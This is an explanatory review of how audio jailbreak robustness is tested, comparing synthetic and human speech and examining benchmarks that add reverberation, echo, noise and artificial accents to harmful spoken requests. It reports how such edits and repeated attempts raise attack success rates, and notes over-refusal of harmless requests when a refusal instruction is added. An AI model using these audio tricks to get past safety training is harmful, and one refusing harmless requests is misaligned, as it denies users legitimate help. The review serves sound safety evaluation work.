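# Synthetic and natural recordings in tests of audio jailbreak robustness

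## How spoken attacks are tested, and what counts as natural speech

An audio language model takes speech or other sound as input, either directly or through a transcript. Voice assistants run on these models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions on making illegal drugs. An audio jailbreak is speech or other sound that gets a model to give a harmful answer when it should refuse. Researchers estimate how well a model resists jailbreaks by giving it many harmful requests and counting the harmful answers.

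Most of the voices in these tests come from text-to-speech, software that reads text aloud in an artificial voice. People who use voice assistants hesitate, speak with many accents and often sit some distance from the microphone. It is not yet clear whether an attack's success rate on synthetic speech also holds for their speech, and the answer depends partly on how a model processes audio.

### Transcribe-first systems and direct models

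A transcribe-first system, also called a cascade or a pipeline, uses a speech recogniser to turn the audio into text and an ordinary language model to answer the text. A direct model skips the transcript. Its encoder turns the sound wave into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), which the language model processes much as it processes words. Both designs are in commercial use. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends the transcribe-first design to anyone who wants to inspect the text or run policy checks before the model answers. One product can also combine the two designs. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o takes in sound directly while a separate moderation program checks a transcript of the user's words and can block the answer.

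In a transcribe-first system, the language model receives only the transcript, so two recordings with the same transcript give it the same input. Transcription errors are usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted in the transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "play the next song in the kitchen" and the transcript reads "play next song in the chicken", one deletion and one substitution over seven words give a word error rate of 2/7, or about 0.29. The rate can exceed 1, because a recogniser can insert any number of words that nobody said. It also weighs all words equally, although a single error can make the answer wrong. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) describes a question about a "mountie" in which the word was transcribed as "Amante". The transcript lost the clue pointing to Canada,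 and the system answered New York instead of the correct answer, Toronto.

In a direct model, different recordings of the same words produce different vectors, so the answer can change even when every word is intelligible. Ideally, the answer to a harmful request would stay the same. Billa defines the acoustic surplus of a task, or what sound adds beyond the words, as I(A; Y) − I(T; Y), where A is the audio, T the transcript, Y the correct response, and I the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The words of a request for a bomb recipe are enough to determine that the model should refuse, so the surplus is close to zero and tone should make no difference.

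An assistant may refuse far fewer harmful requests when they are spoken than when they are written. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *VoiceBench*, gave a range of assistants 520 harmful requests, once in writing and once in synthetic speech. A transcribe-first system containing the language model Llama 3.1 8B refused 96.5% of the written requests and 98.1% of the spoken ones. LLaMA-Omni, a direct model based on the same language model, refused 98.5% in writing but only 11.4% in speech. This comparison is limited because LLaMA-Omni had undergone further training, and because Chen and colleagues counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, even if the answer was useless. Qwen2-Audio, another direct model, refused 96.7% of the requests in both forms.

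Billa's experiments help to explain the spread. They paired direct models with transcribe-first systems that used the same language model, so the main difference was how they handled sound. When sorting spoken news items by topic, the direct model Ultravox and its counterpart gave nearly identical answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Qwen2-Audio and its counterpart reached only 0.54 when judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. Access to the sound brought few benefits. The three open direct models scored between 30% and 44% on recognising emotions in television dialogue, while a transcript-only system scored 52%. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, the strongest transcribe-first system lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the direct models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of the three tasks.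 These results show that the sound of a voice can affect a direct model's answers even when the model extracts little useful information from it.

### One test from start to finish

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, tested whether a speaker's emotion affects whether models refuse harmful requests. They started with AdvBench, a public list of 520 written harmful requests averaging twelve words, which Chen and colleagues had also used. A text-to-speech program read each request in a neutral tone and then in five emotions at three intensities, with the words and the speaker held fixed. At least three annotators listened to each clip, and the team remade any emotional clip on which the annotators disagreed. The final set had 8,320 clips, sixteen for each request.

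Many researchers then use software to alter the finished clip, for instance by adding echo or noise, which produces edited speech. Chen and colleagues removed high frequencies from harmless questions to imitate a distant speaker and deleted pieces of the signal to imitate a bad connection. The Multi-AudioJail benchmark applies reverberation, echo and similar effects to harmful requests. Feng and colleagues gave their clips to ten models unedited.

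A judge model, meaning a language model or classifier that labels each answer as harmful or safe, then did the scoring. Here it was GPT-4o, with instructions to label an answer unsafe if it followed the request and supplied harmful information. The share of unsafe answers is the attack success rate. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, write it as

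attack success rate = (1/n) Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ)),

where n is the number of harmful requests, xᵢ is the i-th request in the form that the attacker presents it, M(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and E is the judge's label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe.

The direct model MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave unsafe answers to 17 of the 520 neutral clips, an attack success rate of 3.3%. The rate rose to 8.0% when the voice was angry. Almost all of that increase came from the most intense anger, which had a rate of 16.9%, compared with 3.5% for mild anger and 3.7% for medium anger. In another model, SALMONN 7B, anger lowered the rate from 34.2% to 22.3%.

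The choice of judge can reverse such a finding. Feng and colleagues also counted answers that lacked a typical refusal phrase such as "I am sorry". Anger made SALMONN 7B less safe by that count, raising the share of non-refusals from 82.7% to 91.3%, but safer by GPT-4o's labels. The two measures can differ because an answer may be neither a refusal nor harmful. A model that fails to make out a request may answer some other question or produce nonsense, and the attack then counts as a failure. A low attack success rate on a noisy recording may therefore reflect poor recognition more than good safety training, and the word error rate for the same recording helps distinguish the two.

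The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In the 2026 comparison of ten open models, plain synthetic readings of 100 harmful requests succeeded 7.1% of the time. The rate was 45.8% when the attacker could try several versions of each request, with different accents, emotions, ages and languages, and any one version working counted as a success. The higher rate reflects a persistent attacker and is a poor guide to how often a single spoken request succeeds.

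Some evidence suggests that refusals are stable across voices. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on varied voices, then tested it with synthetic speech modelled on its three official voices and on 27 English speakers from many countries. Its refusals did not vary across voices. But OpenAI acknowledged that such tests may miss intonation, background noise and cross-talk, and it also reported anecdotal drops in safety when the input had poor sound quality, noise or echo. The way a request is spoken still affects whether later models refuse it, but not in a consistent direction. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which measures how often models refuse harmless requests that look harmful, faster speech made Gemini 2.5 refuse more and MiMo-V2-Omni refuse less. Changing the voice from male to female cut Qwen3-Omni's refusals from 49.8% to 41.8%.

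### Grades of naturalness

Researchers use "natural" for very different kinds of recordings. In its weakest sense, it means an unedited synthetic voice. It can also describe an accent. The Multi-AudioJail benchmark includes two kinds of accented speech, both synthetic. It calls the accent "natural" if the text-to-speech voice was trained on accented English, such as Kenyan English, but not if the voice was trained on another language and then made to read English.

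A cloned voice is closer to a real person's voice than a stock voice is, because the software uses a sample of that person's speech to imitate them reading new text. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) made copies of 507 Turkish recordings and compared them with the originals using a program that scores how alike two voices are. Stock voices scored 0.12 on average and clones from one text-to-speech engine scored 0.55, against 0.70 for two real recordings of the same person. A clone does not copy the pauses and emphasis the person would have used in that particular sentence. Tuncer and colleagues also processed some clones to imitate the original recording conditions, including the background noise and the frequency balance of the speaker's device.

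Human recordings range from scripted to spontaneous speech. *VoxMind* (2026) compares synthetic and human recordings of 150 harmless requests. The voice agent under test scored 93.3% on the synthetic speech and 86.0% on the human recordings. Ninety of the human recordings were ordinary readings, and the other sixty deliberately included stuttering, hesitation or background noise. The seven-point gap therefore combines the effect of a human voice with the effects of disfluency and noise. A planned "um" may also differ from one that a speaker says while thinking. To collect spontaneous speech, researchers need people who are pursuing their own aims. OpenAI has such recordings because some of its users agree to share their voice conversations.

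A human voice and real room acoustics are separate properties of a recording. A person can read into a microphone a few centimetres away, so human speech does not always carry the acoustics of a kitchen or a car. A recording made in a real room may also contain a synthetic voice, because researchers can play a synthetic clip through a loudspeaker and record it again, a method called over-the-air playback. An easier substitute is to apply a room impulse response, a record of how a room alters a short click, to a clean file.

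### Why most tests use synthetic speech

Most safety tests use synthetic speech. A survey by Yang, Ho and Lee (2025), *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models*, found that researchers typically use text-to-speech to convert existing lists of harmful written requests. Even VoiceBench, which includes human recordings for general questions, uses synthetic speech for its harmful requests. Later, larger benchmarks also use text-to-speech. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 6,000 generated spoken queries, some of them safety tests, and uses voice conversion to imitate a wide range of speakers. *JALMBench* (2025) expands 246 harmful requests into 245,355 audio clips by applying several jailbreak methods and varying the language, accent, voice and text-to-speech program.

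Researchers most often cite cost as the obstacle to recording human speech. Chen and colleagues cite it for VoiceBench, and *Do What I Say* (2026), a collection of spoken prompts, also notes that a language model can write text prompts in bulk, whereas spoken ones require recording sessions. Tuncer and colleagues add that recordings depend on the speakers' consent. Consent is harder to obtain when the script is harmful, since a volunteer recording AdvBench would have to read aloud 520 requests for dangerous or abusive material and leave behind recordings of their own voice.

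Synthetic speech also gives exact control. The emotion study needed sixteen versions of every request, about 17 hours of audio in total, with the same words and speaker but different delivery. No actor could hold everything else so constant. Synthetic speech is arguably better for testing whether tone alone can change an answer, which is the question Feng and colleagues asked, but it is weaker evidence about how often people who speak to a product will get harmful answers. OpenAI similarly advises developers to begin with synthetic speech for repeatable comparisons, then replay human recordings, then hold whole conversations with a simulated caller.

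### Three questions about a synthetic test

A synthetic test can be accurate for one purpose and misleading for another, so it helps to separate three questions:

- Does it give the right attack success rate?
- Does it rank models correctly, from safest to least safe?
- Does it identify the particular requests that succeed?

Tests with synthetic speech can give inaccurate scores but still rank assistants nearly correctly. Chen and colleagues took harmless questions that volunteers had recorded on their own devices, made synthetic versions, and scored six assistants' answers to each set on a scale from 1 to 5. All six did better on synthetic speech. Most gained about 0.2 points or less, but VITA, a direct model, rose from 2.15 to 3.21. Only two closely ranked assistants, DiVA and LLaMA-Omni, changed places. A buyer choosing among the six could have relied on the synthetic scores, but a developer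 using them to predict how well VITA would serve its users would have overestimated its score by more than a point.

Models may also rank differently on synthetic and real recordings, though the safety evidence is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives safety scores for an older and a newer voice model on two sets of prompts, one from real users and one synthetic, where higher scores mean safer answers. For conversations in which a user becomes emotionally reliant on the model, the newer model scored lower on the real set (0.82 against 0.88, a difference that was not statistically significant) and much higher on the synthetic set (0.91 against 0.72). The two sets differ in what the speakers say as well as in who is speaking, so the voices may not explain these results. To isolate the effect of the voices, researchers need a paired design, which presents the same requests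 in synthetic and human speech.

Testing whether synthetic speech predicts which individual requests succeed requires using the same requests in synthetic and human recordings. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests succeed in synthetic speech and 20 succeed when people say them. The synthetic test gives the correct success rate. But if only five requests succeed in both, a developer who fixes every failure found with synthetic voices still leaves 15 of the 20 that occur with human speech. Tuncer and colleagues measured the opposite error in speech recognition. Clones from one program gave their best match to real speech on which sentences were hard to transcribe, but the word error rate on those clones was about ten percentage points too low.

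## Tests that add reverberation, echo and noise to synthetic voices

A clean text-to-speech clip has no reflections from walls, no sense of distance and no background noise, but researchers can add these with software. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, edited tens of thousands of harmful clips this way for their benchmark, Multi-AudioJail. One type of reverberation raised the average attack success rate from about 6% to 34%. If ordinary rooms had the same effect, tests on clean synthetic speech would greatly underestimate the risk in people's homes. But the size of this increase depends on what the edits did to the words and on how the team counted a success.

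### How Multi-AudioJail alters its clips

The team machine-translated the 520 requests in AdvBench into five other languages and used a text-to-speech service to read them aloud. Additional voices read 400 requests in accented English. This gave 17,120 unedited clips, and five edited versions of each brought the total to 102,720.

The tests covered five open models: Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, MERaLiON, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Ultravox. Roh and colleagues chose them for their high refusal rates on VoiceBench, where they failed to refuse between 1.7% and 5.2% of harmful requests. All five build on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, so a sound that disrupts Whisper may well disrupt all of them.

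Three of the five edits add reverberation by means of a room impulse response. If x is the speech and h the impulse response, the edited sound is

y(t) = Σ h(τ) · x(t − τ), summed over all delays τ.

The response h gives the strength of the reflections that arrive after each delay. The software starts a copy of this fading pattern at every instant of the speech and adds the copies together, so the end of one word overlaps the start of the next.

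Only one of the three responses represents an ordinary room, with a reverberation time (how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels) of about 0.6 seconds. Another comes from the acoustics of performances on a Teisco, a make of electric guitar, and the third from a railway setting. Few people talk to an assistant in conditions like those two. The ordinary room is also a single example, with one position for the speaker and one for the microphone.

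The echo is simpler, with one distinct repeat of the whole signal:

y(t) = x(t) + α · x(t − Δ).

Here α is the loudness of the repeat relative to the original, and Δ is the delay, about 0.2 seconds.

The last edit is a "whisper" filter, which lowers the volume, removes high frequencies and adds a faint hiss. The published code then scales the clip back up to full volume, so lowering the volume mainly makes the hiss louder relative to the voice. The result is closer to muffled speech than to whispering, because the filter dulls the sound but keeps the vocal fold vibration that is absent from a real whisper.

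### Success rates beside word error rates

Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Roh and colleagues also ran the edited clips through a large version of Whisper to measure word error rates. The table shows both measures for the six languages and for English read by regional voices, such as Kenyan or Australian ones. Before editing, the average attack success rate was 6.2% for the six languages and 2.5% for the regional English voices.

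| Edit | Word error rate, six languages | Rise in success (points) | Word error rate, regional English | Rise in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar response | 0.258 | 27.4 | 0.334 | 32.9 |
| Room response | 0.646 | 23.3 | 0.733 | 29.8 |
| Railway response | 0.712 | 22.2 | 0.744 | 25.6 |
| Echo | 0.108 | 11.7 | 0.131 | 8.3 |
| Whisper filter | 0.102 | 11.7 | 0.670 | 1.3 |

The highest single rate was 61.25%, for MERaLiON on Kenyan English with the room response, up from 4%.

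Roh and colleagues conclude that edits that cause more transcription errors also produce higher success rates. All three kinds of reverberation did cause more errors than the echo and raise success rates further. Among the three, however, the order is reversed. The guitar response has the lowest word error rate and the largest rise in success, and the railway response has the highest error rate and the smallest rise.

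The claim fits the results for standard American English better. Averaged over the five models, the success rates are 2.2% for the whisper filter, 2.5% for the echo, 17.6% for the guitar response, 27.7% for the room and 28.4% for the railway. The word error rates rise in the same order, from 0.092 to 0.476.

For regional English, whether a higher word error rate accompanies a higher success rate depends on the edit. With the guitar response, Kenyan English had the highest word error rate (0.620) and the highest success rate (about 40%), while Philippine English had the lowest of both (0.187 and about 31%). With the railway response, Kenyan English still had the highest word error rate (1.045) but had the lowest success rate (about 25%), while Philippine English had the lowest word error rate (0.478) and the highest success rate (about 31%).

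These figures would make sense if success rose as the words began to blur, then fell once too little of the request could be understood. Roh and colleagues suggest that small errors may let a request get past safeguards that developers trained on text. A model that misses the one alarming word in a sentence might still answer the rest, but if it misses most of the sentence, it has nothing harmful to answer. The Ultravox results fit this explanation. With the railway response, the success rate against Ultravox was 34.8% for Philippine English but only 8.8% for Kenyan English. This is still a guess, because the voices differ in more than how clearly Whisper can transcribe them.

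Kenyan English with the whisper filter looks like the clearest exception to the claim. Its word error rate was 3.46, compared with 0.09 to 0.15 for the other five regional voices with the same filter, yet success rose by only 1.25 points. But an average that high may come from a small number of clips. Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed one per spoken word, so at least 2.46 of the 3.46 errors per word were insertions. Recognisers sometimes repeat a phrase many times. If one clip in ten produced 400 surplus words for a twelve-word request, the average would exceed 3 even if Whisper transcribed the other nine perfectly. The median, or the share of clips above some limit, would show whether Whisper had trouble with most of the Kenyan clips.

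### Conflicting figures in the paper

The echo strength, α, is 0.3 in the paper's text, 0.5 in its code and 0.6 in the baseline of a further experiment on German. The difference matters because the jailbreak success rate against Ultravox in that experiment ranged from 8.3% to 31.5% depending on the echo strength. The experiment's baseline results match the main German results exactly, which suggests that the main test used 0.6.

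The paper's text also gives average word error rates of 1.581 for the railway response and 1.490 for the room, more than double the 0.712 and 0.646 in its results table. The smaller numbers agree with the figures for the individual languages. The claim that spoken attacks succeed 3.1 times as often as written ones applies only to German. Across all six languages, spoken attacks succeed 6.2% of the time and written ones 3.9%, a ratio of 1.6.

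The whisper filter's results are the least reliable. In Spanish, four of its five success rates match those for the railway response to two decimal places, although the word error rates were 0.049 and 0.799. The filter's largest rise, 42.21 points for Ultravox in German, is identical to the result for the guitar response. Two French results for the echo also repeat railway figures. These matches are more likely to be copying mistakes than coincidence. The filter's average rise of 11.7 points across languages therefore deserves little weight, and the 1.3-point rise for regional English may be a better guide.

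### When the model mishears the request

A high success rate under reverberation can arise in two ways. The model may understand a harmful request and answer it, which is a safety failure. Or it may mishear the request and produce something else, which the judge then labels unsafe. The measured attack success rate mixes the two:

measured rate = u · s + (1 − u) · f,

where u is the share of requests that the model understands, s is the share of understood requests that get an unsafe label, and f is the share of misheard requests that get one. Suppose that a model understands half of the requests and the measured rate is 30%. That could mean that it gives harmful answers to 60% of the requests it understands and that the judge makes no mistakes on the rest (s = 0.6, f = 0). It could also mean that it gives harmful answers to only 10% of them, while the judge wrongly flags half of the answers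 to misheard requests (s = 0.1, f = 0.5).

Roh and colleagues do not estimate these quantities separately, but one of their examples shows that f is above zero. An Italian clip asked Qwen2-Audio for a fake news article that could cause panic. The model refused the clean clip, but with the guitar response added it wrote a cheerful announcement of new cards for the game Hearthstone, which Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe. The model had apparently recognised the request for a news article but not the kind of article. In a German example with echo, the same request led to an essay warning that a global crisis could bring panic and chaos. The judge labelled that unsafe too, though the printed excerpt is closer to commentary than fake news.

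The team checked the judge by hand only on answers to clips with echo. For 50 answers in each language, they report that Llama Guard 3 wrongly passed 3.0% as safe and wrongly flagged 1.6% as unsafe. (The figures listed for the five languages average 3.6%, not 3.0%, for the first kind of error.) These rates are low, but speech with echo was still fairly easy to transcribe, with about one error in nine words. Reverberation caused between two and seven times as many errors. The largest rises depend on answers to badly garbled requests, and the judge's accuracy on those answers is unknown.

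Mishearing can also lower the measured rate, as it can with any noisy recording. Reverberation could therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is, depending on the judge.

### Counting only the requests a model understood

One remedy is to leave misheard requests out of the count. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, define such a measure as

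(understood requests that get an unsafe answer) / (all understood requests),

which estimates s in the formula above. They gave 1,400 harmful requests, 100 in each of 14 categories, to Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal in a single synthetic American voice. For each answer, a judge model first decided whether it showed an understanding of the request. It then classed the answer as a refusal, a harmless reply, a risky reply with warnings or a plainly harmful reply. The last two classes count as unsafe.

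The resulting success rates were 9.9% for Phi-4-multimodal and 11.4% for Qwen2-Audio. Both models refused about half of the requests they understood, and around 40% of the answers were harmless but not refusals. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have put both rates at 50% or more. Aloufi and colleagues added no reverberation, so their results can't be used to correct the Multi-AudioJail figures. The same method would work on edited clips, though.

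The judge counts a refusal as a sign of understanding, but a cautious model might say "I can't help with that" to a clip it could not make out. The judge's safety labels are also less reliable than its labels for understanding. A team member who labelled a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with it on understanding 96% of the time, but on the safety class only 68% of the time.

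Comparisons between clean and edited audio can also mislead because reverberation may garble long or unusual requests more than short ones. The requests that a model still understands would then differ from the original set, and the success rate could change even if the model treated each request as before. Comparing only the requests that the model understood in both versions avoids this problem. Researchers would also need to publish u, the share of requests understood, because a model with a high success rate s on the few requests it understands may do less harm than one that understands everything and complies a little less often. For a product, the relevant figure is u · s, the share of all harmful requests that the model understands and answers harmfully.

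### Noise without reverberation

Other kinds of edits had much smaller effects on some of the same models. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) converted 4,700 written questions into synthetic speech and applied 20 edits to each clip. They changed the volume, speed, pitch and intonation, imitated celebrities, added laughter or screams, and mixed in crowd noise, machine noise or white noise. None of the edits added echo or reverberation. Llama Guard 3 again judged the answers, but an answer also had to be longer than 50 words to count as a success. This rule excludes brief acknowledgements but would not exclude a long answer to a misheard question.

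On the 2,497 openly harmful questions, the attack success rate against Qwen2-Audio was 16.8% before editing. The edits changed it by between −7.7 and +1.1 points, and all three kinds of noise lowered it. GPT-4o-Audio, which the team tested on a smaller set because of the cost, started at 0.7% and rose by less than 1.7 points under any edit. Crowd noise affected the larger version of SALMONN much more, adding 27.6 points to its rate of 31.3% on clean clips. For MiniCPM-o 2.6, the three kinds of noise changed the rate by between −4.3 and +1.9 points.

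To look for an explanation, Cheng and colleagues plotted how three of the models represented each clip internally at successive stages of processing. At first, all three models grouped the clips by type of edit, so that noisy clips lay near other noisy clips whatever the speaker had asked. In Qwen2-Audio, the later layers grouped them by meaning, and the edited copies moved close to the originals. In the smaller SALMONN, the clips were still grouped by edit at the last layer examined. This is consistent with Qwen2-Audio filtering out the noise before it produces an answer. However, the evidence is visual, and the plotting technique reduces thousands of dimensions to two, which can distort distances.

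In Multi-AudioJail, by contrast, the guitar response raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen2-Audio by 37.4 points. Language explains part of the gap, because that figure is an average over six languages and the rise in English was 21.0 points. Also in English, the ordinary room added 9.6 points and the echo only 0.8, while the whisper filter lowered the rate by 0.5. Qwen2-Audio therefore looks fairly resilient in both tests as long as the speech is in English and free of reverberation.

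Reverberation may still be worse than noise for this model, since it smears each word over the next, which steady noise does not do. But neither team tried the other's edits, and they used different requests. The jailbreak success rate against Qwen2-Audio on unedited English was 1.9% in Multi-AudioJail and 16.8% in Jailbreak-AudioBench, a difference larger than most of the effects either team measured for this model in English. A direct test would apply reverberation and noise to the same requests at levels that cause equal word error rates.

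An edit that has little effect on average, or even makes a model safer, may still turn particular refusals into harmful answers. Cheng and colleagues combined edits to make 32 versions of each of 262 requests and counted a success if any version worked. The success rate rose from 13.3% to 48.8% for Qwen2-Audio and from 0.7% to 8.4% for GPT-4o-Audio. Some of the increase may come from the extra attempts, because a model that samples its answers at random can refuse once and comply the next time. A fair comparison would also allow 32 attempts with the unedited clip.

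### Edits that keep the words intelligible

If mishearing distorts these results, one solution is to reject edits that damage the words. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreak*, built such a check into their benchmark, AJailBench. It contains 1,495 spoken prompts, which already use jailbreak wording that had worked on ChatGPT in writing. The team then applied changes of speed, pitch and volume, short cuts, fades, added tones and everyday noises such as rain or car horns. An edit was allowable only if

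S(x, x′) ≥ τ,

where S measures how similar in meaning the transcripts of the original clip x and the edited clip x′ are, and τ is the lowest acceptable similarity.

To set the threshold τ, the team had three students rate the intelligibility of 150 clips from 0 to 10. Each clip had undergone between one and fifteen rounds of random edits. After thirteen rounds, most clips scored below 4, which means parts of the speech may be impossible to follow. The team then applied thirteen rounds to the whole collection, compared Whisper's transcripts from before and after, and used their average similarity, 0.638, as τ.

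This standard is lenient because it comes from audio that listeners already found hard to understand. Song and colleagues added some margin by stopping at ten rounds and checking by hand that the edited clips were intelligible. But a clip can pass this check and still lose a detail that changes the answer.

The results suggest that some meaning was lost. Software searched for the allowable edits that made each model's answer least like a refusal. Song and colleagues then measured, among other things, the share of answers without a refusal phrase and the share that GPT-4o judged to violate a safety policy. The share without a refusal phrase rose in all five models tested, for example from 23.5% to 31.4% in GPT-4o's audio version and from 61.1% to 73.7% in Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the share of policy violations fell in all five, including from 35.0% to 24.9% in GPT-4o's audio version and from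 77.3% to 75.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every model's answers also became less relevant to the request.

Song and colleagues present the edited clips as a stronger attack, which is correct on the measure they optimised. The models refused less often, but they also gave fewer harmful answers and their responses were less relevant. The same pattern would appear if the models understood less. The size of the rise is also uncertain, because the starting rates for refusal phrases differ between two results tables. SALMONN's is 13.7% in one and 35.6% in the other.

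Feng and colleagues set a stricter limit in their 2026 comparison of ten open models. If Whisper's word error rate exceeded 0.25 for even one clip in a set of edited English clips, they discarded the whole set and started again from a fresh recording of the synthetic voice. The average error rate in a sample of 160 edited clips was 0.019, or about one error in fifty words. The edits included noise, compression, mild echo or reverberation, and changes of speed, pitch and volume. They also checked their judge against human labels on answers from every type of attack and found high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.86).

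Each request came in twenty versions, one of them unedited, and an attack counted as successful if any version worked. By this measure, the waveform edits raised the average attack success rate from 7.1% to 22.3%. The same team reached 45.8% by varying the voice, but about six in seven of those versions were translations, so the higher figure combines the effects of voice and language.

A request that succeeds with one edit also counts as a success in the best-of-twenty score, so the average success rate for single edits cannot exceed 22.3%. One edit therefore added at most 15.2 points on average, and probably much less. In Multi-AudioJail, the ordinary room response alone added 25.6 points in English. The models and requests were different, but the speech was also less clear, and Whisper made errors on more than a third of the words with that room response. The smaller effect on clearer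 audio is consistent with mishearing having inflated the Multi-AudioJail results.

Mishearing is unlikely to explain everything, though. Audio Flamingo 3, one of the ten models, went from 22% to 62% with waveform edits after which Whisper still transcribed the words almost perfectly. Qwen3-Omni went from 0% to 1%. The sound of a clip can evidently weaken refusals much more in some models than in others, so an average over models is a poor guide to any particular product.

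Feng and colleagues added a written instruction to refuse harmful spoken requests, and the success rate of the waveform edits dropped from 22.3% to 2.2%, though refusals of harmless requests rose from 17% to 46%. Roh and colleagues tried a similar instruction on German clips with the guitar response. The success rate fell from 47.8% to 30.4% on Ultravox but only from 57.8% to 52.3% on Qwen2-Audio, and it rose slightly on MiniCPM-o. The instruction may have helped less in this test because the models misheard the requests, since a model can refuse a harmful request only if it recognises it as one. Differences between the models and between the instructions could also account for the result.

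Feng and colleagues caution that their figures are "not a direct estimate of real-world attack success". All their clips began as synthetic speech, as did those in the other tests described here. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation and plan to add natural recordings to their benchmark.

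## Accents made by text-to-speech

Besides adding reverberation or noise to a finished clip, researchers can vary the voice that reads the request. Accents are an obvious choice because people around the world speak English to the same assistants. Published results on how much accents matter seem to conflict. In Multi-AudioJail, the average attack success rate for one group of accented voices was more than four times the rate for another, while in JALMBench, three accented voices barely changed the average. Much of the conflict comes from what each team counted as an accent.

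### What an artificial accent reproduces

An accent is a pattern of pronunciation shared by many speakers. It includes vowels and consonants (most Americans pronounce the "r" in "car", but many English people do not), rhythm, and intonation, the rise and fall of the voice. It also varies by speaker and situation. Two people from Nairobi may sound different because they grew up with different first languages, and the same person may speak more carefully to a stranger than to a friend.

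How much of an accent an artificial voice captures depends on how developers made it. A regional English voice is trained on recordings of accented English, so it can reproduce the sounds, rhythm and intonation together. A foreign-language voice, such as a Japanese one, produces English words using the sounds of that language. The result may resemble a beginner's speech, but most people who use an assistant in English have had some practice. Other systems try to produce a voice that matches a written description of a speaker. One voice represents only one speaker, so it does not show how much real speakers differ.

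Cheng and colleagues' audio edits, which *JALMBench* reuses as one of its attacks, include converting speech to an "African American", "Caucasian" or "Asian" accent. These labels are crude because they are racial categories, each covering people with very different accents.

Even good commercial voices may blend accents that no real speaker combines. In *Synthetic speech detection in Brazilian Portuguese through accent-related features*, Leite, Valadares and Biscainho (2026) compared 364 Brazilian speakers with 57 artificial voices from eight providers, including Google, OpenAI and ElevenLabs. They focused on sounds that differ by region, such as an "s" at the end of a syllable, which some Brazilians pronounce "sh". The artificial voices often fell in ranges where few human speakers did, and their vowels covered a narrower space. Leite and colleagues call this a "diluted" accent and blame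 training data that mixes many regions without labels.

The differences were large enough for a classifier using 46 measurements of consonants to reach an equal error rate of 3.3%, meaning that it could be set to misjudge 3.3% of the human speakers and 3.3% of the artificial ones. It was more accurate with more than about ten sentences per speaker, as expected if the artificial accents were inconsistent from sentence to sentence. Some of the separation may come from the recordings, because the human speech came from many older collections made with different microphones. Leite and colleagues evened out the loudness and sampling rate, but that does not remove every effect of the microphones. An English voice built to sound Kenyan has a narrower target than a general Brazilian voice, so it may blend accents less.

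Software can also reproduce one part of an accent and miss the others. *Prosodically Enhanced Foreign Accent Simulation by Discrete Token-based Resynthesis* (2025) describes a way to give English speech a Japanese accent without recordings of Japanese speakers of English. In one version, changing the length of the sounds lowered the correlation with native speakers' timing from 0.74 to 0.62, but the correlations for pitch and loudness moved by only 0.01. Changing the lengths also raised the word error rate from 0.88 to 1.05.

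Listeners' ratings are a poor check on whether an accent is realistic. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), listeners gave lower scores to Japanese-accented English than to American English, although most features of the accent came from real human speech. Native English speakers marked down strong accents more than Japanese listeners did, even when the instructions asked only how human the voice sounded. A team that chose test voices by these ratings would tend to discard the strongest accents.

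High quality ratings can also make synthetic accents seem more accurate than they are. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) reports quality scores for accented voices from ElevenLabs and Speechify. African, Australian, British and Indian accents all scored within about a quarter of a point of the American one on a five-point scale, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But that analysis covers only clips whose accent the listener identified correctly, which leaves out the least convincing ones. A voice can also sound clear and pleasant without matching how people from a region speak.

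### The "natural" and "synthetic" accents in Multi-AudioJail

Roh and colleagues call their regional English voices "natural" and their foreign-language voices "synthetic". Averaged over five models, attacks using unedited clips succeeded 2.54% of the time with the regional English voices and 11.42% with the foreign-language voices. The researchers suggest that the models may be sensitive to artificial audio, and that the way the foreign-language voices were generated left traces in the sound. But the same text-to-speech service produced both groups, so the result cannot show that natural speech is safer than synthetic speech.

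Comparing the regional voices with the foreign-language voices cannot show that one way of making an accent is riskier than the other, because no accent appears in both groups. The regional group has one voice each for Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the Philippines, Kenya and Nigeria. The foreign-language group has two voices each for Chinese, Tamil, Korean, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Japanese. A closer comparison would have an Indian English voice and a Tamil voice read the same English requests.

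The results also varied widely among the foreign-language voices. The average success rate was 2.8% for Chinese, 6.0% for Tamil, 13.1% for Korean, 14.1% for Spanish, 15.7% for Portuguese, 18.7% for Arabic and 19.3% for Japanese. The Chinese average is within the range for the regional English voices, 2.1% to 3.2%, which suggests that reading English with a foreign-language voice is not enough by itself to weaken refusals.

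Differences in intelligibility could explain this spread. Japanese has few consonant clusters and few syllables that end in a consonant, so a Japanese voice might turn "desk" into "desuku". The Chinese voices may have had some English in their training data. As with reverberation, misheard requests could then have raised the measured success rate. Word error rates would help test this explanation, but Roh and colleagues report them only for edited clips of the regional English voices.

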